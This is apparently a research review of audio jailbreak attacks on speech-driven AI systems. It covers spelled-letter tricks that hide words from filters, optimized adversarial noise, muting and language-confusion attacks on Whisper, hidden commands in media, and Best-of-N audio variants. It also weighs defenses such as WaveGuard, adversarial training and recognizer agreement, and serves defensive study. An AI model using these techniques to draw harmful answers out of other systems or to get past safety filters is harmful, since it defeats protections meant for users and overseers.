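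### What a recognizer writes for spelled letters

Neither experiment ran the spelled words through a separate recognizer, so we have no measurement of how one would transcribe them, which is what matters most for a cascade. The three likely outcomes have different consequences.

When a speaker spells a word aloud, such as "g-a-r-d-e-n", the recognizer may join the letters and write "garden". The text model then sees the standard spelling, as if the speaker had said the word normally. This seems most likely when the speaker spells quickly or also says the whole word.

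The speech recognizer may instead write "G A R D E N" or "G-A-R-D-E-N". This transcript is faithful, and its word error rate is zero if the reference lists the letters separately, but the word is still disguised. Although the earlier bound on harm still holds, the text model may be much more likely to give a harmful answer to the spelled letters than to the ordinary word.

When a word is spelled aloud, the recognizer may get some letters wrong. The English names of B, C, D, E, G, P, T and V rhyme and are easy to confuse over a poor phone line, so "garden" could come back as "G A R T E N". A text model may still guess the intended word from the rest of the sentence. The error could even help the jailbreak by hiding the word from a filter while leaving it clear enough for the model.

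Training recognizers to avoid the second outcome would make them much less useful. Callers often spell out surnames, email addresses and booking codes, and the recognizer would merge those letters into the nearest dictionary word. A recognizer that transcribes these spellings correctly will probably also preserve a harmful word that someone spells out.

One fairly easy precaution is to give the answering model the original transcript and the guard a second copy in which runs of single letters are joined into words. The guard would then check "garden", while the answering model would still receive a booking code letter by letter. Misheard letters would produce non-words that get past the guard, so it would need to accept some near misses as matches, which would lead it to refuse a few more harmless requests.

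## Optimized noise made for an audio model, played to a separate recognizer

Some audio jailbreaks leave the speaker's words alone and add noise to the recording. A computer search adjusts this noise, called an adversarial perturbation, in small steps until the target model gives the answer the attacker wants. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Kim, Dingeto and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, WhisperInject. In its leading example, a recording sounds like a question about the weather, but the audio-language model replies with harmful instructions. Despite its name, WhisperInject targets audio-language models, not the recognizer Whisper.

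Kim and colleagues took 23 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each one they made a recording meant to draw the matching harmful answer out of a model whose internals they could inspect. In the main test, every recording started as a synthetic voice asking "Can you tell me a positive statement?" The attack success rates depended on the judge:

| Model | GPT-4o, using the StrongREJECT scoring scheme | LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | People |
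|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87.0% | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.5% | 95.7% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 85.5% | 73.9% | 78.3% |

With only 23 requests, each one changes the success rate by more than 4 percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. The effect of the noise is much larger than those differences. When a synthetic voice read the harmful requests without noise, the success rate was 0% on all three models. The attack also worked on the two Qwen models when the voice said "Hello, how are you today?" (87.0% and 88.4%) or "Good morning" (80.6% and 71.0%).

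The paper gives the figures in the first column both as results for three models and as results of three repeated runs, so one breakdown is probably mislabeled. It also presents its sample conversations as weather recordings, but the early replies are encouraging remarks, which suggests that those recordings included a request for a positive statement too. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main finding, that harmless-sounding audio can produce harmful answers.

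### What the search aims at

Let x be the clean recording, δ the added noise and M the audio-language model. The attacker searches for a δ that makes the reply M(x + δ) start with chosen words. Many attacks use the first words of a cooperative answer, such as "Sure, here is", because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. WhisperInject instead uses a complete harmful reply as the target, which the same model produced in an earlier stage of the attack. On average, this worked better than using ready-made harmful text from AdvBench (86.0% against 67.6%), although it worked slightly worse on Phi-4-Multimodal.

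The transcript plays no part in this search. A recognizer f could write exactly the same sentence for x + δ as for x, and the attack on M would still succeed. A rough calculation shows why the noise might affect one model and not the other. For very small changes, the noise shifts a model's score for some output by about

$$g \cdot \delta = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where g is the direction of change that raises the score fastest and θ is the angle between that direction and the noise. The search keeps cos θ high for M and the chosen reply. For the recognizer and some wrong word, cos θ could be anything. One second of audio at a common sampling rate is a list of 16,000 numbers, and two unrelated directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 1/√16,000, or 0.008. Two models trained on speech are not unrelated, so the true value is probably higher,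 and real models don't respond in such a simple way. Still, noise that has a large effect on one model can easily have a small effect on another.

### What a recognizer would write for WhisperInject

Kim and colleagues did not play their recordings to a separate recognizer, so the transcripts are unknown, but their measurements of the sound give some clues. At the strictest limit on the noise, the recordings scored 0.935 on a standard measure of speech intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1. Six listeners also judged whether the recordings sounded like the original sentence. This tests whether people can make out the words, which a recognizer must also do, but a listener could answer "yes" while hearing plenty of noise.

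The noise was probably audible. At the strictest limit, the speech was 7.1 decibels stronger than the noise, so the noise had about a fifth of the power of the speech. The largest change to any single point of the waveform was also far above the paper's stated limit. But Whisper can handle louder noise than this when the noise is ordinary, as Billa's test with babble as loud as the speech showed. If WhisperInject's noise affects a recognizer like ordinary noise, the transcript would usually be "Can you tell me a positive statement?" The text model would then offer a positive statement.

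Loosening the limit on the noise reduced intelligibility to 0.727 at the next limit and about 0.66 at the two loosest, but the attack's success rate stayed between 85.5% and 88.4%. A recognizer would make more mistakes on those recordings, but the mistakes would rarely be dangerous, because a cascade would produce a harmful answer only if the recognizer wrote a harmful request that nobody spoke and that the noise was not optimized to produce.

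The bound from the first section is therefore far too pessimistic for this attack. If the recognizer got 30% of the recordings wrong, the bound on the rate of harmful answers would be at least 30%. But if only one wrong transcript in a thousand led to a harmful answer, the wrong transcripts would add just 0.03 percentage points to that rate, and the user would suffer more from the transcription mistakes than from harmful answers.

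Kim and colleagues conclude that text-based safety filters are insufficient and that defenses must work on the audio signal. That is reasonable where the main model receives the recording, but it doesn't follow for a cascade, where the main model receives only a transcript.

### Whisper's transcripts of other attack audio

The nearest direct evidence comes from *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, for which Chen and colleagues optimized audio against eight audio-language models. They added noise either to a spoken harmful request or to something harmless, and aimed for a cooperative opening to the reply. These are the results on Qwen2-Audio:

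| What the noise was added to | Successful tries | Requests with a success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful request, read aloud | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| Harmless speech | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Sound effects | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Music | 88.2% | 96.0% |

To check how easily someone could notice the attacks, the researchers transcribed the audio with Whisper-large-v3 and had OpenAI's moderation tool rate the text for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The transcripts scored above 0.7 when the noise covered a harmful request and close to 0 when it covered harmless speech, sound effects or music.

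Both results are encouraging for a cascade. The high score means that Whisper's transcripts were usually still recognizably harmful, so the noise had not hidden the request from the text model. SpeechGuard, an earlier attack that also adds optimized noise to a harmful request, scored 0.75 in the same test. VoiceJailbreak, which tells a story in an ordinary synthetic voice without added noise, scored 0.78. The low scores mean that noise on harmless audio did not generally make Whisper transcribe harmful requests, even though the same kind of audio made audio-language models give harmful answers.

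However, a toxicity score is a crude measure of what the recognizer transcribed. Nonsense and a correct transcript of harmless speech both score close to 0. A harmful request with two wrong words could still score above 0.7, but the text model might answer it differently. Chen and colleagues would have shown more by reporting word error rates and passing the transcripts to a text model.

In a cascade, the text model has nothing to refuse if the recorded speech is harmless. If the speaker says the harmful request aloud, the text model still has to refuse it, so transcription can only lower the attack's success rate to what the text model would allow without the noise.

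How much that helps depends on the model. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AdvWave-P, which adds noise to harmful requests read aloud, on all 520 AdvBench requests. On Qwen2-Audio, the noise raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 76.7%. Human labels on a sample of the answers suggested that the judge used to score them was too strict and that the true figure was about 87%. If a cascade's text model gave harmful answers to only 0.8% of the plain requests, as Qwen2-Audio did, and its recognizer mistranscribed 5% of the noisy recordings, at most 5.8% of the requests would get harmful answers.

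LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests without the noise and 61% with it, so removing the noise would lower that rate by only 20 percentage points. Transcription might lower it further, since LLaMA-Omni refused far more harmful instructions in writing than in speech in *VoiceBench*.

### Transfer to other audio-language models

An attacker may not know which system will receive the recording or have access to its internals. The attack then relies on transfer, which means that noise made against one model also works on another. The noise works on an audio-language model if it changes the answer, but in a cascade it first has to change the recognizer's transcript. Success on another audio-language model is only indirect evidence that the noise would change that transcript.

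Chen and colleagues tested the first kind of transfer with noise on spoken harmful requests. They made audio against each of eight models and played it to the other seven, and to two models that cut sound into audio tokens. Averaging their results over the models used to make the noise gives:

| Model that received the audio | Successful tries | Requests with a success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
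| Qwen2-Audio | under 1% | 2% |
| LLaSM | 2% | 10% |
| SpeechGPT | 2% | 12% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen-Audio | 12% | 34% |
| Mini-Omni | 15% | 48% |
| SALMONN | 19% | 67% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 20% | 20% |
| ICHIGO | 24% | 24% |
| BLSP | 37% | 37% |

The table supports a more modest claim than Chen and colleagues' description of the attack as generally effective in transfer. For each model, they left out requests it had answered harmfully without an attack, which left very few for some models. Every SALMONN result for ten tries is a multiple of one third, so these results seem to rest on three requests. By the same reasoning, Qwen-Audio's results rest on eight requests and BLSP's on thirteen. Qwen2-Audio refused the plain requests most reliably, so it was probably tested on all 50, and almost nothing transferred to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that its private training data is the reason.

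The table also has no comparison with ordinary noise of the same loudness. Chen and colleagues did little to limit the size of the noise in these recordings, so some of the successes may come from general damage to the sound. A model that barely refuses a clean request may answer a distorted one, especially if it gets ten tries.

The same kind of audio never got a harmful answer from GPT-4o-Audio, OpenAI's commercial model. The paper also reports success rates of 13% to 34% on this model, but these come from a different test, in which the user asks a harmless question and the attacker immediately afterwards plays a sound meant to make the model reply with one fixed, rude refusal. That reply is a nuisance and shows that someone else can control what the model says, but it isn't a harmful answer to a harmful request.

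The sound in the GPT-4o-Audio test also contained a spoken instruction to ignore the question and give the rude reply. Chen and colleagues mention that some recordings of this kind worked without any added noise, so part of the 13% to 34% may be due to the instruction rather than the noise. A recognizer would transcribe the instruction, and the text model could then follow or refuse it.

The AdvWave-P experiments found no transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction, on 50 requests. Noise optimized for Qwen2-Audio was effective on that model, but LLaMA-Omni already answered so many clean requests that a small effect would be hard to see. Qwen2-Audio almost never answered clean requests, so any transfer from LLaMA-Omni should have been obvious, but the noise was only moderately effective on LLaMA-Omni itself. The lack of transfer to Qwen2-Audio does agree with Chen and colleagues'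 near-zero rates on that model.

Even on a single model, optimized noise can fail when the user's question changes. When Chen and colleagues optimized a sound to follow one particular question, it almost never worked on Qwen-Audio after a different one. To fix this, they had to optimize the sound over several questions. An attacker could likewise optimize over several models, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a way to improve transfer. Their transfer rates may therefore understate what a more determined attacker could do without knowing the target model.

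Whether noise made for one recognizer also works on another is a separate question, which older research has studied. Abdullah and colleagues reported in 2020 that noise made to force a chosen transcript did not transfer even between recognizers with the same design and training data. This result favors cascades, but forcing a chosen sentence is the hardest version of the attack, so the result doesn't rule out noise that only makes a second recognizer get some words wrong.

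### When the recognizer shares an encoder with the target

Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni both use encoders from Whisper, and many cascades use Whisper as their recognizer. This could give an attacker an advantage. In Whisper, a decoder, D, turns the output of the encoder, E, into words. These audio-language models send that output to a language model, L, instead:

$$\text{Whisper: } D(E(x+\delta)) \qquad\qquad \text{audio-language model: } L(E(x+\delta))$$

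If the audio model and the recognizer use exactly the same encoder, E, the noise changes E's output in the same way in both. The attacker's search optimized the noise to change that output, so some of the effect could carry over to the transcript. The attacker would not have this advantage against an unrelated recognizer.

The noise may still leave the transcript unchanged. The search selected changes for their effect on L, and D may be insensitive to them. Training pushes D to write the same sentence for many voices and backgrounds, so it must ignore much of the variation in the encoder's output. The encoders may also differ in practice, because Whisper comes in several sizes and developers often keep training the encoder after attaching it to a language model.

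The available evidence suggests that a shared encoder is not enough for an attack to succeed. Attacks did not transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, although that result has the weaknesses already mentioned. The toxicity scores also support this conclusion, because Chen and colleagues made the transcripts with Whisper-large-v3, and Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from the same version. If sharing an encoder routinely led Whisper to write harmful requests, the transcripts of music and harmless speech should have scored well above 0. Smaller effects are still possible, since a change such as a dropped "not" would hardly affect an average toxicity score.

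A developer worried about this could choose a recognizer that shares no encoder with popular open audio-language models. This would have little downside if the recognizer were equally accurate, but it would only help against noise made for those models. An attacker who knew about the choice could optimize against the new recognizer instead.

None of the experiments described here played the same optimized recordings to both a cascade and an audio-language model built on the same language model. The evidence that transcription protects against these recordings is therefore indirect, and consists of intelligibility scores, toxicity scores and weak transfer. *VoiceBench* used a suitable pair for plain speech, LLaMA-Omni and a cascade of Whisper with LLaMA-3.1-8B. A pair whose audio-language model reliably refuses clean spoken requests would be better, because LLaMA-Omni refuses too few of them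 for the noise to make much difference.

Such a test would need a clean version of each request, one with the optimized noise, and one with ordinary noise of the same loudness. It should record the cascade's transcript as well as its answer. If the cascade gave a harmful answer, we could tell whether the recognizer had changed the request or the text model had answered a correct transcript. Testing a second recognizer with a different encoder would show how much the shared encoder matters.

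### Noise, compression and changes inside the model

Several other defenses try to disrupt the perturbation but still let the audio-language model hear the recording, which preserves the tone of voice and background sounds that a transcript discards. Chen and colleagues tested MP3 compression, AAC compression, and added random noise. All three lowered the success rate of optimized noise added to spoken harmful requests. Random noise lowered it most, but the attack still worked on more than 20% of requests within ten tries. When the attacker played a sound after a user's question, the success rate stayed above 90% with each defense.

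Chen, Kim and colleagues help explain why such defenses work. They split AdvWave-P's noise into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech untouched. Removing any single band cut the attack's success rate from 76.7% to between 5% and 29%. Making all of the noise slightly quieter, so that it lost the same amount of energy, left the rate at 75% to 79%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the quieter noise stayed much closer to the original than the noise with a missing band did. Still, the attack seems to depend on most of the pattern being intact.

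A real filter can't remove the noise without also removing speech at the same frequencies, so these figures don't show how well one would work. Attackers can also design noise that needs only some of the frequencies. In a small test with 20 requests, noise optimized to use about half of them, chosen at random, succeeded 86% of the time on average. Attackers can allow for echo in a room too. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen-Audio, a sound played through a loudspeaker after the user's question never worked unless the search for that sound had allowed for echo. When it had, the sound worked for 70% or 100% of questions within ten tries, depending on where the loudspeakers stood.

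ALMGuard, a defense that Jin and colleagues published in 2025 together with the AdvWave-P attack, adds one fixed sound pattern to every recording, at frequencies chosen to reduce jailbreaks without hurting speech recognition much. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether AdvWave-P relied on those same frequencies. Suppressing the attack's noise there left a success rate of 15%, compared with an average of 17% for randomly chosen frequencies, so the choice made no clear difference. This test covered only the choice of frequencies, so it doesn't show how well ALMGuard itself works.

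Activation patching intervenes inside the model by replacing some of its internal numbers with numbers from another run. Chen, Kim and colleagues used it to study AdvWave-P rather than to stop it. They removed a band from the noise, which usually breaks the attack, then copied in the internal numbers from a run with the full noise. This restored the attack in 83% of cases when they patched the point where the audio enters the language model, and in none when they patched layer 18 of 32 or any later layer. The experiment couldn't show where in the model the attack operates, because it used 12 recordings and patched one layer at a time, and by the later layers the model has already used the earlier numbers elsewhere. It therefore gives developers little guidance on where to put a defensive patch.

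Detection looks more promising in the same paper. Given an AdvWave-P recording and a speech recording with ordinary noise or compression, a simple classifier that used only the strength of each frequency band ranked the AdvWave-P recording as more suspicious 99.9% of the time. A cascade could use such a detector to reject suspicious recordings before transcribing them. However, the classifier was trained to detect only this attack, and the recordings were not optimized to evade it.

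## Attackers who know the recognizer is there

The attackers in the previous section optimized their noise against audio-language models, so any effect on a recognizer was accidental. An attacker who knows that the target is a cascade would attack the recognizer. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack, and a defense that hasn't been tested against one may be much weaker than it looks.

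### Two steps to a harmful answer

To get a harmful answer this way, the attacker must make the recognizer write a sentence, w, that nobody spoke, and the text model must then comply with it. With f for the recognizer and δ for the noise added to a recording x, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(f(x+\delta)=w)\,P(\text{harm} \mid w).$$

Suppose an attacker tries to make the recognizer write a plain harmful request. If the recognizer writes it 80% of the time and the text model gives harmful answers to 2% of such requests, the attack works 1.6% of the time. Even complete control of the recognizer would raise that only to 2%. To do better, the attacker needs text that already works as a typed jailbreak, and someone who has that can usually just say it aloud, as Chen and colleagues' spoken jailbreaks showed.

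An audio-language model gives the attacker more freedom than a cascade does. Noise can push the model into internal states that no typed sentence would produce, and any harmful reply counts as a success. In a cascade, the attack has to pass through a readable transcript. The text model's safety training applies to that transcript, a filter can check it, and a developer can find it in the logs.

Controlling the recognizer is more useful when the attacker isn't the user. Someone could hide a command in a video, so that the viewer hears harmless speech while a nearby assistant receives an instruction. If the assistant can open websites or send messages, safety training against harmful requests may not stop the instruction, because it may look innocent. An attacker who wants to go unheard may not need to fool the recognizer. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that spoken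 commands people could not hear still reached speech-driven systems as intelligible text.

An attacker who can control the recognizer's output could also use text that is normally lost in speech, such as GCG's gibberish suffixes. The attacker would have to make the recognizer write a long string of non-words exactly, which is probably much harder than making it write a short command.

### How far attackers can control Whisper

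Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked nine versions of Whisper with full access to the models' internals. In one test they only tried to spoil the transcript. In another they tried to make Whisper output a short command to open a malicious website, and counted only exact matches as successes. The table gives their results for the five multilingual versions. The middle columns are word error rates, and the optimized noise had one ten-thousandth of the power of the speech.

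| Version | Clean speech | Random noise as loud as the speech | Very faint optimized noise | Clips transcribed as the chosen command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% |

For every version of Whisper, the faint optimized noise did slightly more damage than random noise 10,000 times as powerful. Whisper's good results with babble and other ordinary noise are therefore weak evidence of how well it withstands an attacker.

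The last column is based on only 17 clips, so each clip changes a result by about 6 percentage points, and the differences between versions may be due to chance. The four English-only versions transcribed the command for 76.5% to 100% of the clips. Fooling the larger multilingual versions took louder noise, but even for the largest, the noise had on average only about 1/450 of the speech's power. That average exceeds the paper's stated noise limit, so the figure for the largest version probably includes clips that should have counted as failed attacks.

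These attacks are less practical than the percentages suggest. Olivier and Raj had to compute new noise for each clip and add it to a digital file, which an attacker can't do while someone is speaking. They also didn't pass the transcripts to a language model, so their figures cover only the first factor in the formula above.

### Silence and the wrong language

Making a recognizer write nothing is easier, because the same sound can work on almost any recording. Whisper stops writing when it produces an internal end marker. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper versions that, when played before someone's speech, usually made the model produce this marker immediately. The transcript was empty for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, depending on the version. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The recordings that still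 produced text were unusually long on average, and their transcripts lost 42% to 85% of their words, depending on the version.

In a cascade, an empty transcript leaves the text model with nothing to answer, so this attack is a nuisance rather than a jailbreak. It is more serious for a transcript guard, because the guard has no text to block while an audio-language model receives the whole request. Raina and colleagues point out the same risk for services that moderate speech by transcribing it. A developer could treat an empty transcript as a warning whenever a separate detector finds speech in the recording. In tests by Raina and colleagues, Whisper's own speech detector never classed the muted recordings as silent.

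The sounds did not transfer between versions of the model. When Raina and colleagues played the sound made for the tiny version to the base, small and medium versions, it silenced none of the recordings. The sound made for the medium version also failed on the smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to the end marker having no sound in the real world. A word such as "zoo" does have one, so different models learn similar representations of it. Each model's response to the end marker is an accident of its own training, so there is no reason to expect a sound that triggers the marker in one model to trigger it in another.

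Attackers can also make Whisper misidentify the language. Its multilingual versions detect the language before transcribing, and Olivier and Raj found that even fainter noise could change the result. On the medium version, the word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and to 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian in some of the tests. A single noise pattern, reused for every recording, raised the rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. In the worst-affected languages, the transcripts were mostly a nonsensical mixture of the real language and the wrongly detected one. But the error could also put a request into a language in which the text model refuses less reliably.

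### WaveGuard and adaptive testing

Detectors for attacks on speech recognizers existed before audio jailbreaks, and several seemed to work very well until someone designed an attack to evade them. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier detector that later researchers fooled every time. It compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript.

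WaveGuard works on a similar idea. It transcribes the recording, alters the sound slightly, transcribes it again and compares the two transcripts. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same text twice, whereas adversarial noise is fragile and the attacker's sentence should fall apart. If d measures the difference between two texts and g is the alteration, WaveGuard flags the recording when

$$d\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big) > \tau,$$

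where τ is a threshold set in advance.

Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard with five alterations against two attacks on the recognizer DeepSpeech. They first used an existing attack, then one of their own that searched for noise that would make DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence both before and after the alteration. The table shows how often WaveGuard correctly classified recordings as adversarial or harmless, where random guessing would score 50%.

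| Alteration | Attacker unaware of WaveGuard | Attacker aware of WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the sampling rate and restoring it | 100% | 50.0% |
| Rounding the values of the waveform | 98.5% | 50.0% |
| Weakening very low and very high frequencies | 99.5% | 50.0% |
| Rebuilding the sound from a Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% |
| Rebuilding the sound by linear predictive coding | 100% | 86.0% |

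The adaptive attack made three of the five defenses useless, although all five look equally good in the left column. Against the filter in the third row, the attack needed hardly any more noise than it would have with no defense.

The other two held up better because they discard the original waveform and build a new one from a description of the speech. A Mel spectrogram records the strength of the sound in a set of frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing, but leaves out the exact timing of the waves. Linear predictive coding describes each short stretch of sound as the output of a simplified vocal tract. Rebuilding the sound removes any noise that doesn't change these descriptions. To survive, the noise has to change something that matters to how the speech sounds, which is hard to do quietly. With the noise limited to the same level as before, the chosen sentence never survived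 either method intact, but it survived the other three 72% to 81% of the time.

Both methods failed when Hussain and colleagues allowed noise more than 25 times the size needed against an undefended recognizer. People would hear noise that loud, but an attacker alone with a voice assistant has no one to hide it from.

A neural vocoder, a model that generates a waveform from a spectrogram, gave a similar result. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) placed one in front of a DeepSpeech recognizer and attacked the two together. The recognizer didn't output the attacker's phrase (its word error rate against that phrase was 93%), but it also got nearly all of the real words wrong. For a cascade, blocking the phrase matters more, because a garbled transcript is rarely a harmful request.

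The same caution applies to newer results. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) investigates attacks that suppress part of Whisper's transcript and suggests that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defense. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such a filter cut the word error rate under the muting attack from 99.5% to 7.5%. But they made the muting sound without the filter in place, and WaveGuard's filter also looked nearly perfect when tested that way.

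### A private recognizer

If attackers need access to a recognizer's internals, a developer might keep the recognizer private. Many private recognizers are public models, such as Whisper, that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own recordings. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested whether keeping these copies private protects them. They fine-tuned four public recognizers, two of them versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. Then they made adversarial noise using only the public originals and played it to the fine-tuned copies.

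The noise raised the fine-tuned copies' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning helped a little, since the same noise raised the public models' rate to about 136%, but a recognizer is useless at either rate. The weakness remained after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

Two differences may explain why this attack transferred when the muting sounds failed even between two sizes of Whisper. The muting attack needs one particular output that each model represents differently, while Nafez and colleagues needed only wrong words, and they attacked fine-tuned copies, which share most of their original's internal structure. Their attack makes the error term in the first section's bound so large that the bound gives no assurance. But it did not try to make the copies write a chosen sentence, so it doesn't show that anyone could put a harmful request into a private recognizer's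 transcript.

A recognizer trained separately from any public model should be safer, but training one is expensive, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggests separate training isn't enough. Liao and colleagues changed the internal features that a speech model extracts from a recording, then used a vocoder to turn the result back into sound, instead of adding noise to the waveform. They made these recordings using only Whisper-small, whose word error rate rose from 4.8% to 75.4%. On the same recordings, the word error rate was 53.0% for Whisper-large, and 39.8% and 42.1% for a HuBERT and a Wav2Vec2 recognizer, which have a different design from Whisper.

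People could still understand the altered recordings, which ten volunteers transcribed with an error rate of 5.5%. The attack also worked in a small test that played recordings through a loudspeaker into a phone microphone. Speech recognition had a word error rate of 78.2% on the altered speech, compared with 7.5% on unaltered speech. The attack changes features of the speech itself, so WaveGuard's stronger alterations may preserve those changes. With WaveGuard in place, the error rate on Whisper-small was still 57.0%, but Liao and colleagues don't report how often WaveGuard would have raised an alarm.

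### Adversarial training

A developer can also train the recognizer on recordings that contain adversarial noise, paired with the correct transcripts. In Nafez and colleagues' experiments, the standard form of this training cut the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. Their own method, TransferBreaker, cut it to 27.8%. On clean speech, TransferBreaker raised the rate modestly, from 16.4% to 18.9%.

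TransferBreaker combines several kinds of training, and the reason becomes clear only with an adaptive attacker. In this test, the attacker knows the training method, applies it to the public model with different data, and makes noise against the resulting copy. These are averages of the paper's word error rates for Polish and Portuguese on three of the recognizers:

| Training | Clean speech | Noise made on the public model | Noise made on the attacker's defended copy |
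|---|---|---|---|
| On noise made against the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| On that noise, plus standard adversarial training | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The simplest of the three training methods does best against noise made on the public model but clearly worst against an attacker who copies the defense. TransferBreaker does best against that attacker, though it still gets more than 40% of words wrong and is only slightly better than the plainer combination.

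Adversarial training also works mainly against the kind of change it was designed for. Liao and colleagues tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small. The strongest older attack they compared produced word error rates of 30% to 39% on these models. Their own attack produced 67% to 71%, nearly as high as on the model without adversarial training. They did not train a recognizer on speech altered by their own attack, which would be the obvious next step for a defender.

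### Two recognizers that must agree

An attacker who can spoil two transcripts may still be unable to make both recognizers write the same false sentence. A cascade could use this by sending each recording to two recognizers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and answering only if they agree. With x′ for the altered recording and t for the correct transcript, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x') \le P(\text{harm} \mid t) + P(f_1(x') = f_2(x') \neq t).$$

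Errors that differ between the recognizers no longer count. They lead to a refusal or a request to repeat the question.

The most useful evidence for this comes from Żelasko and colleagues. They made recordings that forced an attacker's phrase on one of two recognizers, DeepSpeech 2 and the newer Espresso, and played them to the other. Measured against the attacker's phrase, the targeted recognizer had a word error rate of 4% to 5%, while the other had a rate of about 100%, so essentially none of the phrase carried over. However, Espresso still got 18% of the speaker's real words wrong on recordings made for DeepSpeech 2, and DeepSpeech 2 got 81% wrong on the louder recordings made for Espresso. A second recognizer is therefore better for detecting an attack than for recovering what the speaker said.

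*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses disagreement among ready-made recognizers to detect attacks, and reports 99.88% accuracy. Those recognizers and attacks are now old, and the paper warns that attacks able to transfer between recognizers might appear later. The feature-level attack does transfer, but it only spoils transcripts. It would probably spoil the transcripts of two differently designed recognizers in different ways. If so, the recognizers would disagree and the cascade would refuse to answer.

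An adaptive attacker would optimize against both recognizers together. Raina and colleagues tried this with their muting sounds. A sound optimized against the tiny and base English versions of Whisper silenced only one of the two. After they added the small version to the search, the resulting sound silenced both tiny and base on 98% to 99% of recordings, but never small. Two sizes of the same model are therefore a poor pair. A defense that only checks whether the two transcripts match would also miss a sound that silences both recognizers, because both transcripts would be empty.

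The main drawback of requiring two recognizers to agree is that it would block honest users. If each recognizer transcribed 80% of requests perfectly and their errors were independent, both would be perfect only 64% of the time, so a system that required identical text would reject about a third of harmless requests. A practical system would have to tolerate small differences, but then it might also accept two transcripts that differ by a single "not". It could avoid some of these mistakes by sending both transcripts to the text filter and blocking the request if either one looks harmful. Raina and colleagues suggest using several different recognizers as a possible defense, but they note that this multiplies the computation required and that deployed systems rarely do it.

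## Changes of speed, pitch, noise, accent and emotion

An attacker can change how a request sounds without optimizing noise or knowing anything about the model. Ordinary audio software can speed up a recording or add music to it, and a speech synthesizer can read the same sentence in another accent or in a panicked voice. The attacker can then try many versions and keep any that get a harmful answer.

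### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this approach. They had people read out 159 harmful requests and made random variants of each recording by changing its speed, pitch and volume and adding noise, music and other voices. They sent a model up to 7,200 variants of each request and stopped at the first harmful answer. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand those it marked as harmful. The attack succeeded on 59% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% with the voice version of GPT-4o and 87% with DiVA, an open model. All four models date from 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

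Changing one property of the sound at a time raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points at most. Hughes and colleagues also tried 480 combinations of changes on all the requests, and none worked on more than 4% of requests with either Gemini model. When they sent Gemini 1.5 Flash the recordings that had already worked once, these got another harmful answer only 15% of the time on average, with a median of about 2%. The attack worked about a tenth as often when they sped up the speech by 10% before applying the same changes.

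These attacks seem to succeed more by chance than by finding a change that reliably gets past the model's safeguards. Each variant gives the attacker another try, and a few succeed. Hughes and colleagues found no link between the topic of a request and the changes that worked on it. A classifier that used the changes and the original recording ranked a successful variant above an unsuccessful one only about two thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

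They meant the variants to stay intelligible but report no transcripts or word error rates, so we don't know how often a recognizer would have written the same sentence. Judging by their tests of single changes, the words were probably still clear in the successful variants, and a recognizer should handle those best. Success fell almost to zero when the speech ran at more than three times normal speed, probably because the words became hard to understand. Noise and music worked best when the request was louder than the background, and background voices rarely helped.

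### Twenty versions on ten newer models

Feng and colleagues ran two smaller searches on their ten open models, with 20 versions of each request. One was the search over ways of speaking. The other kept the same synthetic voice and edited the signal, changing properties such as speed, pitch, noise, echo and compression. They tested both with VoiceShield, the guard built on Whisper, and with a defensive prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates:

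| Defense | Plain speech | Search over speaking style | Search over signal edits | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

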